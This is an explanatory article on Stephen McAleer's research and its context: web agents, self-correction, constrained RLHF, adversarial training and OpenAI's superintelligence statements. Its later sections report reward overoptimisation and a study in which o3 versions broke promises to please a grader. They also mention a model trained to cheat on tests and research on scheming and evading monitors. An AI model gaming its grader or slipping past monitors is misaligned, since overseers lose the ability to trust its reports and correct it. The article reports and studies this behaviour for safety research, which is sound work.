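In one task, the agent has to use a command-line terminal to delete a file whose name ends in ".rb". The model can plan to delete the file at the start, but the full name isn't on the screen until the agent lists the files. State grounding then lets the model put that name into the delete command. The RCI agent succeeded at this task every time, while CC-Net, the strongest earlier system, never did.

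The terminal task comes from MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web pages on which agents tick boxes, fill in forms, forward emails and so on. Kim and colleagues tested 55 of its tasks, using GPT-3.5 for most and GPT-4 for some, with two or three demonstrations in the prompt. They compared the agent with two main rivals:

- WebN-T5-3B, a language model that its developers had trained further on 12,000 demonstrations. RCI scored 41% higher.
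- CC-Net, which combined reinforcement learning with imitation of 2.4 million demonstrations, or about 6,300 hours of human work. CC-Net had the higher average, but on some tasks it chose the text to type from a ready-made list. A version without the list scored about 6% below RCI.

Matching systems like these with a handful of examples was a striking result at the time. The comparison was not perfectly even, because the team left out some tasks whose web pages were too long for the model to read and shortened others by reducing the number of emails or posts on the page. The agent was also weak at tasks that required planning. It succeeded in only 56% of games of noughts and crosses, where it failed to block an opponent about to win. It succeeded in 20% of attempts to guess a number from 0 to 9 using feedback. Its plan there was to try every number in order, which took more than 50 steps,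 and it sometimes strayed from the plan.

### Whether models can correct themselves

Kim and colleagues also tried RCI on eight sets of reasoning questions, and it appeared to help on all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 85%. But the experiment ended revision once an answer matched the correct one, so the model revised only wrong answers and its accuracy could hardly have fallen.

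When the team removed this help, RCI did worse than asking the question once on seven of the eight sets. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 73%, and on a set of common-sense questions it fell from 65% to 46%. The model was told to look for problems but given no new information about whether there were any, and it found fault with correct answers and changed them.

Later research confirmed this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time generally failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback and often made it worse. That study relied on prompting, but training can produce a different result. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues rewarded a model for second attempts that improved on the first, and it learned to correct itself without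 outside help at test time.

These findings apply less directly to the computer-task results, because the later steps there use new information. State grounding uses what is on the screen, and agent grounding uses a strict test of whether a command has the right form. Criticism of the initial plan most resembles the failed reasoning experiments, because it happens before the model acts.

### Search on real websites, and agents in late 2026

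An agent can get more feedback by trying an action and seeing what happens. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) had an agent try several actions on copies of real websites, score the resulting pages with GPT-4o and go back to the most promising one. This raised its success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the VisualWebArena benchmark and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. The search could need up to 20 times as many calls to the model, and it suits only actions the agent can undo, which rules out placing an order in a real shop.

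The same model performed considerably better with an improved search method. *WebOperator* (2025) reports a 54.6% success rate on WebArena with GPT-4o, using a search that checks more carefully which actions it can safely reverse. People complete about 78% of WebArena's tasks.

RCI and the models it used are now part of the history of computer-using agents. A more demanding test is the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a high-effort setting, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2's score was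 more than sixteen times the best one from October 2025, though the model still fell short on more than half of the projects.

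## Agent safety, alignment and the arrival of superintelligence

Reinforcement learning can train an agent to do this kind of work only if something scores the results. Scoring is easy for a Rubik's Cube, which is either solved or not. It is much harder for a chatbot's reply, so developers collect people's ratings of sample replies, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the chatbot to score highly with the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a hard enough search for high scores will find replies that it wrongly scores highly. One of McAleer's papers addresses this problem by turning the training into a two-player game.

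### Reward models that work only up to a point

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the problem using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on the first one's ratings, then a language model to score highly on the second. Past a certain point, further gains on the second model's score lowered the gold-standard score. Researchers call this overoptimisation. In a chatbot, it can lead to padded answers or invented facts that make an answer sound expert.

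Developers often combine several reward models, each for a different quality, by adding up their scores with fixed weights. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied overoptimisation in this setting. McAleer was the last of its seven authors. The team trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two rewards. One, METEOR, compared the wording of the model's line with that of the line in the original conversation. The other checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. To stand in for human judgement, the team averaged several other automatic measures of the wording's quality and variety.

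When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose to a turning point, which they call the proxy point, and then fell. Because the rewards are correlated, training on one also moves the other, so the best combination of the two differed from the pair of separate proxy points. Stopping early doesn't solve this, since one reward may pass its proxy point before the other reaches its own.

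Their solution was to treat the proxy points as targets:

maximise *V*₀ subject to *V*ᵢ ≥ θᵢ for every reward *i*

Here *V*ᵢ is the average score on reward *i*, and θᵢ is its proxy point. *V*₀ is a reward for staying close to the original GPT-2, based on the same kind of log-ratio that holds DeepNash near its reference policy. On its own, *V*₀ would leave the model unchanged, so all the learning comes from the constraints. The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a weight μᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and look for

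max over policies, min over μᵢ ≥ 0, of *V*₀ + Σ μᵢ(*V*ᵢ − θᵢ)

This is a zero-sum game in which the policy is trained to maximize the total and the multipliers are adjusted to minimize it. Suppose the METEOR target is 0.20 and the policy scores 0.15. The METEOR term is then −0.05μ, so μ rises, METEOR counts for more in the policy's reward, and the policy does best by improving its METEOR score. Once the score passes 0.20, the term is positive, so μ falls towards zero and the policy goes back to staying close to the original model.

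In this version, the METEOR score can drift above 0.20 as a side effect of other changes. A second version requires *V*ᵢ to equal θᵢ and lets the multipliers go negative. At a score of 0.25, the opponent would choose a negative weight, and any further gain on METEOR would reduce the policy's reward.

Both versions did better on the evaluation score than ordinary training with fixed weights, and the version with exact targets finished slightly ahead. The comparison was fair in tuning effort, since the team spent ten runs tuning the fixed weights and ten finding the proxy points. The advantage also held when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low made the score level off early, and setting them 10% too high brought overoptimisation back. Another variant adjusted the targets during a single run, which saved a lot of computing, but the range of workable targets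 was small enough that its starting guesses may already have been decent.

The results come from one small model, one set of conversations and two rewards. Neither reward was trained on human ratings, and nobody asked people which replies they preferred. The "true" quality was an average of formulas, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method can hold scores at chosen levels than that it improves conversation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single reward based on a language model, as a comparison method.

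The theory shares a gap with the game papers. Even in an idealised version of the problem, only the averages of the policy and the multipliers over training are certain to converge, but developers normally want to use the final policy. The method also needs occasional access to the true measure of quality, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. If people can supply that only rarely, finding the proxy points becomes expensive.

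### Keeping an adversary within reason

The opponent in constrained RLHF can only change weights. In other methods, the opponent controls the conditions in which an agent works, such as the friction of a floor or the position of an object. Training against the worst case is meant to produce an agent that can cope with any conditions, but an unrestricted opponent will make the task impossible, and the agent will learn to give up.

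*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that has to fetch a bowl. An adversary hides the bowl in an easy cabinet, an awkward one or a locked one, and the robot pays a penalty for a failed attempt. When the adversary can use all three, the robot never tries to fetch the bowl in any equilibrium, which is the wrong behavior to learn if real users never lock the bowl away.

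Their method, FARR, limits the adversary to conditions in which a good enough agent could succeed. It counts a condition *e* as feasible if

*U*(best response to *e*, *e*) ≥ λ

where *U* is the agent's average total reward and λ is a threshold that the developer picks. An adversary that chooses an infeasible condition pays a large penalty, 500 points in the bowl example. Its best choice is now the awkward cabinet, and the robot learns always to try. The developer never has to list the impossible cases by hand.

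The team also tested the method on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a goal that the agent can't see. The agent loses 1 point for each step without reaching the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. An unrestricted adversary always puts the goal in the lava. The agent would then lose 20 points by searching dry land, so it learns to jump into the lava at once. Choosing the goal's position at random had the same effect, because most positions were lava. With λ set at −10, FARR ruled out the lava goals and the agent learned to search the platform.

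On three simulated robots pushed by random forces, FARR generally gave the best worst-case results under feasible conditions, though at some thresholds a rival method did about as well. Lanier and colleagues used PSRO to find the equilibria. They had to train a separate agent on each condition to judge whether it was feasible, and they searched for new conditions at random instead of training the adversary. Both steps would be hard to scale up. FARR also makes choosing the threshold λ part of the difficulty, because setting it too high would exclude conditions that the agent will meet.

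### Models that aim at the grader

Overoptimisation remains a practical problem. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that had learned only to predict an expert model's numerical scores was overoptimised within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Updating it fixed the problem only briefly. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more resistant.

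GPT-2 drifted past its proxy points by trial and error, but a more capable model can represent the process that scores it and work out what that process rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to see from outside because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same thing as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

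The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The team used training instead of a prompt because a capable model might recognise an instruction in the prompt as a test.

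They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions were also more likely to use the programming style they believed the grader preferred. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, training made much less difference. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted by 86 points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

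These figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because safety training could have changed its behaviour. The promise-breaking comparison also uses two versions from one run. But the result is a serious problem for the constrained RLHF approach, which finds the proxy point by watching for a fall in the score on a trusted evaluation. A reward-seeking model may optimise for that evaluation too, so the score might never fall.

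### His documented safety work

In October 2023, the same month as the constrained RLHF preprint, McAleer also co-authored a long survey, Ji, Qiu and colleagues' *AI Alignment* (2023). It gives alignment four aims (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality) and divides the field into work on training systems to be aligned and work on checking and governing them afterwards. He was 20th of 25 authors, so the survey is weak evidence of his own views.

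There is much less public evidence of his work after he left academia. VentureBeat (2025) reported that he described himself on X as working on agent safety at OpenAI. The dblp list of his papers, last updated in August 2025, has only one from that year, on exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023. Much of the work inside AI companies never becomes a paper, so the list can't show how much safety research he did at OpenAI. With so sparse a record, particular OpenAI or Anthropic results shouldn't be credited to him unless an author list names him. He isn't an author of the reward-seeking study, for instance.

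His mentor profile at MATS lists projects he would like to supervise but no resulting papers. The topics include monitoring coding agents, reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) and scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Another is adversarial training for monitors and reward models, in which one model looks for ways past a monitor and the monitor learns from them.

Adversarial training is the topic closest to McAleer's game research. An attacker looking for a way past a monitor is looking for a best response to it. A failed attack doesn't prove that the monitor is sound, just as failing to exploit a Stratego strategy doesn't prove that it can't be exploited.

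McAleer also lists scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't reliably check themselves. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why this is difficult when the work is alignment research. Using human approval to train an AI to do this research removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they tend to miss. This is another case of overoptimisation, with the reviewers acting as the reward model.

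They also worry about how to combine evidence. If two independent tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, both will miss it 1% of the time. If the tests share a flaw, both could still miss it 10% of the time. AI researchers with the same weights and training data are likely to share flaws, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight, such as having models debate each other, don't deal with this well.

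Automated research already works where there is a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark. The result is impressive, but all ten failures have public benchmarks, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is mostly about judgements that no benchmark measures.

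### The superintelligence post

McAleer's best-known public statement is a one-sentence post on X from January 2025, in which he wrote that he kind of missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". VentureBeat dates the post to 3 January and Windows Central to 4 January, a difference that time zones could explain.

Taken literally, the post implies that "we" now know how to create superintelligence. McAleer doesn't specify whether "we" means OpenAI or the whole field, and he doesn't say that anyone had built superintelligence or when they would. Even a known method can take years to carry out, and people who believe they know a method are sometimes wrong. The post was also a wistful aside without an argument, so it shows something of the mood of one OpenAI safety researcher but very little of the evidence behind the claim.

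Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more careful claim two days later. He wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI usually defines, according to TIME, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But he described superintelligence as something OpenAI was beginning to aim for, whereas McAleer had written as if the method were already known. Altman thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029.

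Some people thought this was hype. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, listed ways its o1 model fell well short of AGI and suggested that simply making language models larger was bringing diminishing returns. The writer Ed Zitron complained that the press printed everything Altman said as if it were true. OpenAI had a commercial interest in sounding close to a breakthrough, and outsiders had no way to check what its staff had seen.

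On 20 January, Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that Altman had dismissed online "hype" after a rumour spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. This didn't contradict McAleer, who never said in his post that OpenAI had built anything. The episode does show how easily people could turn a claim to know how to build something into a claim to have built it.

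Nearly two years later, the diminishing returns that Marcus described have not stopped progress, as agents' rising scores on freelance projects show. It is less certain whether AI is now speeding up its own development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November, the News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

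OpenAI's leaders now talk about superintelligence differently. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They evidently think superintelligence can be built, as McAleer's post implied, and that nobody has built it yet.
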